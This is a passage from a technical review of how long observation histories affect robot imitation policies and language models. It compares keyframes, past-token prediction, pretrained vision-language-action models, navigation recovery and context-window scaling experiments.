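The puzzle row gives partial credit for each piece because complete successes were very rare (two out of 18 for past-token prediction and for keyframes, and none for the others). Without that row, the averages are 17% with no history, 10% with a plain history, 25% with past-token prediction and 53% with keyframes. Keyframes have a large advantage with or without the row. The gap between no history and a plain history is small given how few trials there were, but these tasks require memory, so a plain history that brings no overall improvement is doing some harm.

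The robot's behaviour also suggested that it was relying on false cues. In the marshmallow task, the policy with a plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp when it was already holding marshmallows. The policy appeared to repeat the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras showed.

Past-token prediction helped only when past actions revealed the state of the task. In the puzzle, the arm's past positions show which pieces it has moved. In the drawer search, the arm pulls away both when a drawer is empty and when it fails to grasp the keys, so the policy cannot infer from the arm's movements alone whether to move on. In a simulated task, the demonstrators picked up lemons in an arbitrary order. Reconstructing their movements meant memorising which lemon they chose, and past-token prediction did worse than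 using a plain history.

Keyframes also have drawbacks. A wrong answer from the vision-language model can make the robot press the finish button too early, and a slow answer can arrive after the policy has had to decide. On the mug task, the success rate rose from 60% to 70% when the researchers supplied the one frame needed to tell the mugs apart, so detection errors reduced success modestly. Someone also has to know in advance which events matter and write a question for each task.

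Dashora and colleagues also tested a keyframe policy modelled on Big Picture Policies, which averaged 66.8%. In one test, the policy still made errors when it had perfectly timed keyframes in both training and use. Shifting the keyframes by small random amounts in training improved it considerably, but large shifts made it worse again. Keyframes make histories resemble each other, but if their timing is too uniform in training, the policy has trouble with a keyframe that arrives slightly early or late.

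Sobol Mark and colleagues also varied the amount of data on the mug task, from 200 demonstrations to 900. Extra demonstrations at first lowered the success rate of the policy with a plain history, which caught up with the keyframe policy only later. They suggest that the early drop came from more varied behaviour, since five operators with different habits had recorded the data. If so, variety first made the histories harder to learn from and helped only once there was enough of it. This result supports the scale argument for one task, but with more data than is usually collected.

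### History lengths at three data sizes

Agarwal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the effect of data much more systematically. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, with several history lengths and three amounts of data for each task: the amount researchers would typically collect, half that amount, and double it.

| Task | Demonstrations | Longest history (time steps) | Effect of a long history |
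|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No loss at any data size |
| Fit a square part onto a peg | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Clear loss with 50, no significant loss with 200 |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Clear loss with 80, smaller loss with more data |
| Push a block to the centre and back | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Loss with 24, gain with 48 or 96 |
| Carry a brick to the centre and back | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Gain at every data size |

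Only the last two tasks require memory, because the robot has to return the object to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations of the pushing version, a policy with a long history still did worse than one with a short history, even though the short history doesn't show which side the object came from.

Skills that require precision needed more data than skills that tolerate error. In the carrying task, the gripper was on average more than a centimetre from where the demonstrations placed it, but it could still hold the brick. An error of that size matters much more in pushing, because a block pushed off-centre turns away.

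Agarwal and colleagues changed only the history length within each task and data size, so the losses fit the long-history argument. The losses shrank with more data, but this only partly fits the scale argument because the added demonstrations were not more varied.

The recovery is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the coverage argument. Going from 24 demonstrations to 48 hardly changes the share of possible 80-step histories that the data contain, yet it turned a loss into a gain, so the policies evidently did not need to have seen most histories. A small test by Dashora and colleagues gave a less hopeful result. A simulated agent saw its goal once, at a random moment, and had to remember it until the episode ended. With the full history as input, success fell as episodes became longer, and it appeared to level off even as the number of demonstrations grew.

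Two features of the MIT study make its results look somewhat better or more certain than they are. Each result comes from a single training run, so the error bars leave out the variation between runs. Agarwal and colleagues also saved several versions of each policy during training, tested all of them in simulation and reported the most successful. They believe that when data are scarce, early versions of long-history policies do better because later ones have overfitted. Testing a dozen versions hundreds of times each is rarely practical on a real robot.

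### Clumsy movements and lapses of memory

In the two tasks that require memory, a robot can fail by dropping or misplacing the object, or by returning it to the wrong side. Agarwal and colleagues therefore counted how many rollouts brought the object to the centre and back to either side, and how many of those chose the right side. If 60 out of 200 rollouts finish the movement and 57 of them end on the correct side, the success rate is only 28.5%, but the policy's memory was right 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

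Policies with a long history nearly always chose the correct side when they finished the movement, because the history gave them the information they needed. But the long history also made their movements worse, and most failures happened because the policies had not learned to handle the object well enough.

The missed grasps that Torne Villasevil and colleagues saw on real robots fit this pattern. Sobol Mark and colleagues also list failed grasps and objects dropped in the wrong place among the faults of a plain history. Dashora and colleagues sorted the failures of their plain-history policies in simulation. All the failures in a bar-balancing task were movement errors, as were half of those in a drawer task, where the policy often chose the right drawer but narrowly missed the handle. But every failure in a cube-counting task was a memory error.

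Clumsiness could still come from false cues. In the demonstrations, the arm's earlier path predicts its next movement well, because the operator rarely misses. A policy that relies on this path instead of the current image will reach for the place where the object usually is at that point in the motion. But a network can also become less precise just because it has more inputs and too few examples, and none of these studies edited the history to test which explanation is right.

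Failures of movement can't always be separated from failures of memory. With only four time steps of history, the MIT policies often failed to finish the carrying task, because a gripper around a brick looks the same on the way to the centre as on the way back. The policies kept changing direction, and their jittery movements led to collisions and failed grasps. A longer history improved the movements in that task by showing the policies which stage they had reached. Measuring memory only on rollouts that finish the movement may also overestimate it, since those rollouts probably resemble the demonstrations most.

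### Better predictions and worse driving of the arm

For one network design on the peg task, Agarwal and colleagues compared the success rate with the error on held-out recordings. With 50 demonstrations, longer histories lowered the error on both training and held-out data but also lowered the success rate. De Haan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2019, and the long-history argument predicts it.

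In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem with more data. For each history length, they trained one diffusion policy on all 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task. As the history grew from one step to ten, the average error on held-out actions fell from 0.149 to 0.132. The success rate rose from 47% with one step to 51% with five, then fell to 48% with ten. Comparing only one step with ten would have missed this decline.

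The same study shows that training with a history creates dependence on it. Policies trained with ten steps but given only one in use succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 47% for policies trained with one step. The policies with a longer history had therefore come to rely on past frames for something they could have learned to do from the current observation alone.

### Network design and mixed history lengths

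The MIT study also compared three ways of feeding a history into a diffusion policy. The most common design uses a convolutional network to remove the noise from the actions. A method called FiLM joins all the time steps into one long vector, which adjusts the network's internal values. The second design keeps the convolutional network but uses cross-attention, which processes the time steps separately and learns how much weight to give each one. The third, a diffusion transformer, also uses cross-attention but replaces the convolutional network with a transformer.

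With short histories, the two convolutional designs did about equally well. With long histories and little data, cross-attention did better than FiLM, and the gap shrank as Agarwal and colleagues added demonstrations. This fits the theory that a network that receives its history as one long list of numbers needs more examples to find the few that matter. But cross-attention is not enough by itself, because the diffusion transformer also uses it and did worst, failing almost completely on the pushing task that requires memory.

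Agarwal and colleagues then tried training a single policy on many history lengths. In the version for scarce data, training starts with the shortest history and adds longer ones over the first half of the run. After that, 80% of the examples use the full history and the rest use shorter ones. The short examples prevent the policy from depending entirely on distant frames, while it learns from the long ones to use those frames when they help.

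With half the usual data, this method raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best fixed long-history policy and matched the best short-history policies. With the usual amount of data, it raised success on two of the tasks and did not lower it on a third. Unlike keyframes, the method does not require anyone to decide which events matter. It may not remove the problem completely, since Yang and colleagues' ten-step policies were also trained on every length from one to ten and still did slightly worse than the five-step ones.

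### Where the results conflict

Results for plain histories conflict most clearly on the peg task, called "square". In Torne Villasevil and colleagues' experiment, a history of 16 steps cut success from 79% to 17%, while the MIT policies lost little when they had enough data. Network design is a likely reason, because Torne Villasevil and colleagues used a smaller version of the diffusion transformer, the design that did worst in the MIT comparison. Their recordings also came from several people with different strategies, whereas the MIT group used recordings from skilled operators.

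Another difference is that all the main MIT policies reconstruct their past actions, so what Agarwal and colleagues call simple lengthening already includes part of the past-token remedy. They tested that part separately and found no clear benefit from it alone. They also tested the other step in Torne Villasevil and colleagues' method, in which the policy draws several candidate chunks and carries out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. This step had gained Torne Villasevil and colleagues about 5% on difficult tasks. In the MIT test, successes rose from 175 to 176 out of 200 on one task and from 188 to 190 on another, changes no larger than chance could produce.

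The results also differ on freezing the image encoder, which turns each camera image into numbers. To save computing time, Torne Villasevil and colleagues trained the encoder with a short history, froze it, and trained only the rest of the policy on long histories. They saw no drop in performance. When Sobol Mark and colleagues froze an encoder on the password task, success fell from 55.5% to 43.5%. The MIT group found that freezing often helped when combined with past-token prediction, though not on the pushing task that requires memory.

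The amount of data may explain part of this. A frozen encoder cannot learn false cues from long histories, which helps with 50 or 100 demonstrations. But it also cannot learn anything new about past frames, and that is a greater loss with the 600 demonstrations of the password task. The encoders were also trained differently. Sobol Mark and colleagues took theirs from a policy that had only ever received the current observation, which did not train the encoder to represent details such as whether a finger is touching a button in an old frame. They also froze it without adding past-token prediction, so they did not test the combination that worked for Torne Villasevil and colleagues. Needing memory is not the deciding factor, because the latter group's frozen encoders reached 98% and 93% on tasks that require it.

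The marshmallow task produced the most direct contradiction. The robot must move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that may already contain some, then signal that it has finished.

| | Sobol Mark and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 250 | 100 |
| History | 4 past frames over 12 seconds | 92 consecutive time steps |
| Future actions predicted | 50 | About 16 |
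| Past actions reconstructed | Only with past-token prediction | Yes |
| Cameras | 4 | 2 |
| Result with a plain history | 25% success | High success in 20 trials |

The successful policies had fewer demonstrations, so more data cannot explain their success. Network design is also unlikely to explain it, because all three MIT designs did about equally well on this task. Reconstructing past actions may have helped, but in Sobol Mark and colleagues' version it raised success only to 35%.

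The difference in frame spacing is a more promising explanation. Frames three seconds apart don't show how the arm has just been moving, and they can miss a quick event such as a drop. But Dashora and colleagues found the opposite on their own tasks, where policies given every past frame never succeeded and policies given evenly spaced frames sometimes did.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the robots also differed, and that a badly aimed grasp can still succeed when the bowl is full of marshmallows, which may be why 100 demonstrations were enough. On Sobol Mark and colleagues' robot, a policy with no history did better than one with a plain history, at 40%. The MIT group did not test a short history on its robot, so its result shows that a long history can work on this task but not that it works better than a short one.

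## Robot models pretrained at scale and then given long histories

The diffusion policies compared so far learned each task from between a dozen and 900 demonstrations. The scale argument is about models with much broader pretraining, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups gave such models longer histories. Most groups kept the pretraining fixed and varied only the history, so it is often clearer what a pretrained model can do with a history than why.

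### Adding frames to a pretrained model

In *ContextVLA*, Jang, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied both pretraining and history length. They trained policies on the square-peg task with either one camera frame or the last eight. A diffusion policy did much worse with eight frames, as in Torne Villasevil and colleagues' experiment, but two VLAs, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, did not. Jang and colleagues then kept the design of each VLA and changed only which parts started from pretrained weights. When only the image encoder was pretrained, eight frames again lowered the success rate. When the vision-language model at the core of the policy was also pretrained, the drop shrank or disappeared, even if the policy had no pretraining on robot data.

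The scale argument predicts this result, but the usual explanation for why scale helps, that varied data contradict false cues, fits it less well. A model pretrained on images and text has rarely been trained on the cues in a robot's recordings, such as the earlier path of the arm, so its pretraining data can't have done much to contradict them. Jang and colleagues attribute the result to the vision-language model's ability to follow events over time. Another possible explanation is that a very large network with random initial weights overfits a small set of demonstrations, and does so more easily when its input is eight images instead of one.

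Pretraining did not protect every model on every test. The table gives success rates in percent after fine-tuning. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the WidowX test, policies learn from recordings of a real robot arm and then act in a simulation of it, so the test images look different from the training images. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that predicts actions as tokens.

| Test | Model | 1 frame | 8 frames | 8 frames, past ones compressed |
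|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO | π0-FAST | 93.4 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.5 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| WidowX | π0 | 41.8 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
| WidowX | π0-FAST | 59.0 | 64.5 | 70.7 |
| WidowX | GR00T N1.5 | 29.2 | 5.0 | 31.8 |

In the WidowX test, GR00T N1.5's success rate fell by more than half when it was given eight raw frames. Jang and colleagues had frozen its vision-language model during fine-tuning, but updated every part of the other two models. A frozen model cannot adapt to the extra frames, but this can't fully explain the drop, because GR00T N1.5 lost almost nothing on LIBERO. Nearly all of π0's average gain came from one of the four tasks, putting an aubergine in a basket, where its success rate rose from 39% to 64%.

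The last column shows Jang and colleagues' own method, which averages all the past frames into a single token after the second layer of the vision-language model. In the WidowX test, all three models did better with this summary than with the raw frames. On a real robot, speed may explain part of such an advantage, since π0 took 227 milliseconds per prediction with eight raw frames and 96 with the summary. But the WidowX test ran in a simulator, which normally waits for the model, so speed is unlikely to explain those results.

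Tests on real robots were mixed too. In *HAMLET*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) added four past frames to the input of GR00T N1.5 and tested it on three tasks that need memory, with 24 trials of each. Average success rose from 29% to 46%, but on one task, covering a cube with a cup and stacking a second cup on top, successes fell from nine to eight. Average success reached 76% with their own method, which also condenses the past. It stores a few learned tokens for each time step and passes them through a small transformer.

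Adding even one past frame can make a policy perform worse. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a later NVIDIA model, GR00T N1.7, to put the roof and a wheel on a toy car. With partial credit for each stage, the policy that saw only the current frame scored 57%, and the policy that also saw one past frame scored 39.5%. In another test, a person removed the roof after the robot had installed it. The policy without history put it back in 10 of 20 trials, and the policy with one past frame did so in 3.

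Jiang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, spurious correlations and a mismatch between the timing of events in training and in use, but they did not test either by editing the frame. On a second task, building small electrical circuits, the same extra frame raised complete successes from 3 in 20 to 8 in 20.

### Memory during pretraining

All these policies received their extra frames late, in the training for a particular task. Torne and colleagues put memory into the pretraining itself.

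MEM's short-term memory is a modified image encoder. An ordinary encoder cuts an image into patches, which exchange information through attention. In MEM's version, every fourth layer also lets each patch attend to the same patch in earlier frames. The upper layers then discard the earlier frames, so the main model receives only as many image tokens as it would from a single moment, but those tokens include information about the past. The change adds no weights, and the encoder starts out identical to the original when given a single frame. During pretraining, the model received six frames, one second apart. Later training extended this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

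The base model, π0.6, has no memory, so it had to guess on some tests. When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, π0.6 found it 25% of the time. MEM did well on tasks like this and performed about as well as π0.6 on tasks that need no memory. Its training did not include past-token prediction or any other extra task meant to prevent copying.

Torne and colleagues also took a π0.6 model that had learned from the same varied robot data one image at a time, and added the video encoder only in the final training for each task. This version was much worse at using past frames, though still better than a version of π0.6 that averaged its past frames into one token.

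The models compared first received a history at different stages, but their robot data was equally varied, so Torne and colleagues are inferring that variety helped. If anything, the result counts against relying on variety alone, because the weaker model had it too. Testing the claim would require pretraining the same model, with memory, on an equally large but uniform collection. The variety would also have to be of the right kind, since a model can learn other shortcuts from datasets that barely overlap.

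The weaker result could also arise without false cues, because a model that has only ever seen single images may miss what the earlier frames contain. The matching performance on tasks that need no memory could be partly due to the encoder, which passes information about the past to the main model only through the tokens of the current image. A policy that receives every old frame in full has more opportunity to misuse them.

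### Longer histories in pretraining

Jiang and colleagues varied the length of the histories in pretraining, from 128 time steps (about four seconds) to about 8,000 (over four minutes). Their model, RoboTTT, stores its history in fast weights, which belong to small networks inside the part of GR00T N1.7 that produces actions. Ordinary weights stay fixed once training ends, but fast weights go on changing while the robot works. At each time step the model turns its current tokens into a key K and a value V, then adjusts a small network f so that f maps the key more closely to the value:

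new weights = old weights − η × gradient of ‖f(K) − V‖²

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. To recall something, the model passes a query through the adjusted network. Since the number of fast weights never grows, a prediction takes no longer five minutes into a task than at the start.

After pretraining, every version received the same kind of further training on three assembly tasks, with histories of about 1,000 steps. The average completion score was 43.9% for the version pretrained on 1,000-step histories and 71.5% for the version pretrained on 8,000-step histories. Jiang and colleagues also pretrained a second design, Gated DeltaNet, at the same history lengths. This design also keeps a memory of fixed size but updates it by a simpler, linear rule, and its scores showed no upward trend as the pretraining histories got longer.

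RoboTTT's score rose from 43.9% to 71.5% as the pretraining histories got longer, though it should have fallen if longer histories always made false cues worse. However, the experiment varied the length of the history only in training. In a rollout, every version carries forward what it has stored since the episode began, and the three tasks take one, two and five minutes on average. A thousand time steps last about half a minute, so the versions pretrained on short histories met far longer ones in use than in training. Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason for those versions' weaker results. The rise probably reflects, at least in part, how well the training histories covered those in use. People who argue that long histories make false cues worse because training covers them poorly would expect the same result.

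The amount of data also changed with pretraining length. Every version received 30,000 updates, each using 64 sequences for lengths up to 4,000 steps and 16 for longer ones. The 8,000-step version could therefore process up to twice as many time steps as the 1,000-step version (16 × 8,000 against 64 × 1,000 per update). The actual difference was smaller because only 17% of the recordings were longer than 4,000 steps. Extra data can't fully explain the improvement, since Gated DeltaNet had the same schedule and did not improve.

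That contrast suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem. Both designs learned from the same mixture of two-armed robot recordings and first-person video of people, and both had the same long histories. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a linear memory cannot extract much from thousands of nearly identical frames. Consistent with this, replacing RoboTTT's small networks with linear ones lowered its score by 27% in a separate test on the toy car.

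In the main comparison, the full RoboTTT system averaged 79% over the three tasks, against 42% for GR00T N1.7 with no history and 56% for Gated DeltaNet. It was also the only policy to finish the five-minute task, which it did in 2 of 10 trials. RoboTTT could also take instructions from its history. After watching one video of a person assembling a circuit that was not in its training data, it built the same circuit in 6 of 10 trials, while Gated DeltaNet did so in none. The language instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build.

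### What a policy takes from a minute of video

A high score doesn't show which parts of the history a policy relies on. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by editing a trained policy's input history.

Their policy gives a pretrained vision-language model up to a minute of video, at two frames a second, and has no special memory. The model already accepts video with a text timestamp on each group of frames. A minute of video takes up about 5,600 tokens of the model's 262,000-token context window. The model then writes one sentence describing what the robot should be doing now. The network that produces actions receives the robot's joint positions and the model's internal representation of that sentence, but none of the video.

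On RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated memory tasks, this policy succeeded 88.3% of the time. Yin and colleagues also built three versions with a reduced history on the same pretrained model. One that kept eight evenly spaced frames, without their order or times, reached 31.5%. Compressing the history into 64 tokens gave 22.6%, and a running memory of 16 tokens gave 20.6%. In *ContextVLA* and *HAMLET*, by contrast, a summary worked better than raw frames. The tasks probably account for some of the difference. RoboMME's tasks depend on details such as which object appeared first or how often something happened, and a summary made in advance may have dropped them.

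These comparisons all use one pretrained model, so they do not measure what pretraining contributed. The policy also had help that most imitators lack, since another vision-language model had labelled every demonstration with the robot's current subtask. Sobol Mark and colleagues had tried something similar by training a policy to predict how many buttons it had pressed, but the predictions failed in rollouts. The larger pretrained model may be why the labels worked here, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

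Yin and colleagues' policy scored 97.5% with thirty seconds of history on LIBERO, a benchmark that doesn't require memory, matching the best result they cite from other models. So a long history need not hurt a pretrained policy's performance, at least when the test resembles the training data.

The edits give some idea of why. In one task, the robot has to pick up and place an object a set number of times. When Yin and colleagues masked one completed round in the video, the policy's count fell by exactly one and the robot made an extra pick. Masking a stretch of the same length without a pick changed nothing. In another task, they replaced a magenta cue with a red one from a different recording, and the robot reached for the red block. The policy evidently relied on the events themselves, since a rule such as "stop after forty seconds" would not have been affected by the masked round.

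Yin and colleagues describe these edits as individual cases and don't give a success rate over many rollouts. In another test, they set all the written times to zero. This had no effect on a task about where a block was hidden, but it roughly halved success on a task that involves counting button presses. They take this to mean that explicit times help the model separate repeated events. It could also mean that the policy estimates the count partly from elapsed time, as in the example of the robot and the box. A video in which every time is zero is also unlike anything in training, and that alone might have confused the policy.

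### After a wrong turn

The strongest evidence that pretraining does not fix spurious correlations comes from navigation. *MOON* (2026) examines four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. All four build on pretrained vision-language models and receive past camera frames.

The researchers counted a policy as off its route once it was more than two metres from the path given in the directions. They restarted the simulator from that state and ran the policy twice, once with its history and once with only the directions and the current frame. They did the same for policies that were still on their route and for policies that had left it at least ten steps earlier.

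| Position of the robot | Cases | Success with history | Success with history cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 1,465 | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just off the route | 915 | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Ten or more steps later | 779 | 13.1% | 26.3% |

The history helped until the policy made a mistake, and then it halved the chance of recovery. All four policies showed the pattern in the first two rows.

The way the cases were selected biases the comparison. The cases on the route come from runs in which the policy, with its history, never strayed, and the rest come from runs in which it did. This makes the history look better in the first row and worse in the others. After a failure, almost any change to the input might look like an improvement, but the researchers tried several other changes, and most helped far less than clearing the history.

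The next table covers the 779 later cases and shows how many percentage points lower the success rate was with each kind of history than with none.

| History given to the policy | Success lost (points) |
|---|---|
| The full history | 13.2 |
| The full history, shuffled | 13.0 |
| A full-length history from another scene | 12.5 |
| Its own history up to the point where it left the route | 10.0 |
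| Copies of the current frame, same length | 8.7 |
| Noise, same length | 7.7 |
| Its own last two steps | 3.5 |
| Four steps from another scene | 1.4 |

Removing the frames from the wrong corridor recovered only about three points. Frames from an unrelated scene did almost as much harm as the policy's own frames. About 60% of the harm remained even when the history showed only the present view or nothing at all. Most of the harm therefore does not depend on what the frames show, though the harmful histories are all long.

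*MOON* proposes that a long history has itself become a false cue. In every training recording, a long history came from an expert who was still on course, so it coincided with whatever experts do in the middle of a route. This correlation breaks as soon as the policy gets lost.

The policies' movements fit this idea. After a step forward, an expert on the route kept going without turning in 31% of cases. An expert placed just off the route did so in 2%, because it nearly always had to turn back. The policies with their history kept going in 50% of cases on the route and 48% off it, so being off the route barely changed how often they turned. With the history cleared, the figures were 20% and 11%.

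Here a single feature, the length of the history, causes most of the harm, whereas the usual argument about long histories is that every added second brings more features that might mislead. Selecting frames more carefully would help only if it also shortened the history, as keyframes do. Yin and colleagues masked frames without changing the length of the video, so a policy can pass this test and still depend on that length.

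The noise control has weaknesses. Noise and sequences of identical frames may disturb a policy simply because they are unfamiliar. So many useless tokens may also dilute the useful ones, so that the policy fails to respond to the wall in front of it and takes its most common action. The short history from another scene makes the first explanation less likely, since four irrelevant steps did little harm, but it can't separate dilution from reliance on history length.

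History length also does not mean quite the same thing in all four policies. Two of them always sample seven or eight frames, so a longer history spaces the frames further apart without adding more. For those two, extra tokens cannot explain any harm that appears beyond eight steps. One of those two lost only 8 points with its full history, whereas the other three policies lost between 12 and 16.

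These tests show that starting from a pretrained vision-language model is not enough to prevent the effect. Nobody varied the pretraining, so it is unknown whether a larger or more varied pretraining dataset would have weakened the effect.

### Learning from failed attempts

MEM had a related problem in its long-term memory, which consists of text. Besides the video encoder, the system has a high-level policy that decides on the next subtask and keeps a running summary of what has happened. When the robot has put away a plate and then picks up a bowl, the policy adds the bowl to the summary. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the subtasks in each recording, marked which had failed, and asked it to keep only what would still matter later. With this summary, the robot could work on tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen.

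Torne and colleagues also tried a simpler memory that lists all the previous subtasks word for word, and it did much worse than the summary. They suggest that repeated subtasks are the reason. Most demonstrations contain an instruction such as "pick up bowl" only once, but a robot that misses the bowl three times has it in its list three times. The summary doesn't change until the bowl is in the gripper. So a model with very broad pretraining still struggled with a word-for-word record of its own failures, and shortening the record helped here too. However, the paper does not report how often the robot failed after a repeated subtask compared with other times.

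The other way to deal with such histories is to train on them. For two tasks that were hard for π0.6, Torne and colleagues collected recordings in which an attempt fails and a better one follows. One task was picking up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height, and the other was opening a fridge without knowing which way the door swings. They kept the failed attempt in memory while training the model on the correction. The model with memory learned to change its approach after a failure, and did much better than a memoryless model trained on the same corrections.

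Jiang and colleagues did much the same with 100 recordings of the toy-car task in which a person stepped in after the robot's mistakes. Training on the human corrections alone raised the scores of RoboTTT and Gated DeltaNet by 13% on average. When the history also included the robot's mistakes, which the models were not trained to imitate, scores rose by 36% for RoboTTT and 29% for Gated DeltaNet, even though Gated DeltaNet had gained nothing from longer pretraining.

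*MOON* applies both remedies to a fifth navigation policy. When a detector estimates that the policy has left its route, the system clears the history once and switches to a version of the policy trained with reinforcement learning to recover from such states. The success rate on a standard set of 1,839 routes rose from 63.8% to 69.0%. Clearing the history at random moments, without the recovery training, lowered it to 58.2%.

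When the detector handed over to the recovery policy without clearing the history, success was 67.4%, not significantly below the full system. The recovery policy had trained only with cleared histories, yet it performed far better with a long one than the policies without recovery training had. Recovery training apparently removed much of the harm caused by a long history. MEM's pretraining mixture also contained the robot's own attempts and human corrections. If those protected it, even a very large and varied dataset could lack the most important recordings.

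## Language models trained with longer context windows

Pretraining a large robot model takes a lot of compute, so most of the robot experiments kept the pretraining fixed. Small language models need far less, so researchers can pretrain dozens of them and change only the context window. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) did this to test the common assumption that, given enough long text to fill it, a longer window can only help.

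### Seven window lengths, one training budget

The experiment used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters (adjustable weights), with seven context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. The training text came from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and included only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window contained more of the same book. Every model processed 10 billion tokens, in four passes over 2.5 billion, with the same number of updates. The long-window models used more computing time, so a lack of it cannot explain their results.

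The test questions came with no additional text. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked at a context window of about 2,048 tokens. Models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. Performance declined beyond those lengths in models of every size.

To check whether length alone was responsible, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the experiment at the two smallest sizes, filling each window with 512-token pieces of different books. These windows were just as long, but their distant text was unrelated. At every window length, the loss on ordinary text stayed within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens, so both the early gain and the later decline depended on related text.

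A stitched window of 32,768 tokens is full of irrelevant features but did no measurable harm, which counts against one version of the long-history argument. The formula for the largest chance correlation predicts that these correlations should be tiny with billions of training tokens.

Uzunoglu and colleagues think that having related text in the context window reduces a model's need to memorize facts. If chapter one of a history book says that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, a model that can still see chapter one can copy the fact in chapter three. A model with a short window has to store the fact in its weights, where it will also be available for answering questions when the book is not in context.

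The models may also have lacked practice with short passages. With a 512-token window, every prediction uses fewer than 512 tokens of history, but with a window of 32,768 only 1.6% of predictions do. The test passages were short, and the best window was longer for longer passages. It was 512 tokens for news sentences averaging 28 tokens, 2,048 for story passages averaging 88, and 8,192 for Wikipedia extracts averaging 504. The stitched windows don't rule this explanation out, because a model trained on them never has more than 511 tokens of related history and so gets constant practice at predicting from short histories.

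Tests on longer inputs have given the opposite result. *LongNet* (2023) reports that loss on test inputs of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens fell as training windows grew. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) found that further training on 512,000-token sequences improved results on 64,000-token inputs. The decline that Uzunoglu and colleagues measured therefore applies to short inputs, and doesn't show that their long-window models became worse at predicting books.

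### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled relevance directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents. None, four or all eight were relevant and supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another subject. Each document was a single sentence written by another language model, and all eight totaled only about 200 tokens, so the experiment varied the relevance of the history but not its length.

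The researchers then tested each model on new questions with supporting documents, with documents that pointed towards a wrong answer, and with no documents. The table gives accuracy in percent. The number before each arrow is for training with no relevant documents, and the number after it is for training with eight.

| Model size | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
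| 0.6 billion | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern context addiction, in which a model does well with useful context but badly when the context is missing or wrong. The drop without documents was statistically significant at every model size except 8 billion parameters. Models trained on eight relevant documents also answered questions without documents slightly less accurately than before any fine-tuning, so they had apparently learned to read the documents but learned little about the subject. Training with four relevant and four irrelevant documents still produced most of the increase in errors on misleading documents.

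The drop in scores when the models were tested without documents was not caused by the unfamiliar format. Every training question had come with eight documents, so the researchers put eight irrelevant documents in front of each test question. The models trained on relevant documents scored within half a point of what they had scored with no documents.

After training on eight relevant documents, models of every size had a similar gap between their accuracy with supporting documents and with misleading ones, from 61 to 66 points. Compared with training on irrelevant documents, this gap was 43 points wider in the smallest model but only 18 points wider in the largest. The increase was smaller in the largest model because it already followed the documents more closely when trained on irrelevant ones, with a gap of 43 points compared with 22 in the smallest.

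### How context replaces stored knowledge

Uzunoglu and colleagues support their explanation with a short proof. Let τ stand for the facts and regularities behind the training data, and let I(W; τ) be the amount of information about them in the model's weights W. For a window of k tokens, they define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that allows an average error of at most ρ

A longer context window never requires a model to store more information in its weights, because the model can always ignore the extra tokens. Formally, I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ) for window lengths m > k. For example, if a prediction depends on which of 1,024 equally likely facts is true, a model without the answer in its window needs to store 10 bits in its weights to be right every time, while a model that always has the answer in its window doesn't need to store any.

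The proof concerns what a model needs to store, but a trained model can store more. Experiments are needed to determine whether models learn to store less when they need less.

The experiments used four artificial tasks and models of up to 7.5 million parameters. Each prompt contained worked examples of a rule, such as "flip every bit", followed by a new case. In the tests, the examples followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. In two tasks, operations on bits and rearrangements of letters, training with more examples per prompt made the models follow wrong examples more often. It made no difference in an arithmetic task. In a cipher task, only the longest prompts had an effect.

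In the two affected tasks, the average size of the gradient (which determines how training changes each weight) also fell as the number of examples grew. Uzunoglu and colleagues take a smaller gradient as a sign of a simpler solution, and conclude that models depend on context when using it is easier than learning the rule. But gradients also tend to shrink when a model's error is small, whatever the cause, and four tasks are too few to confirm the conclusion.

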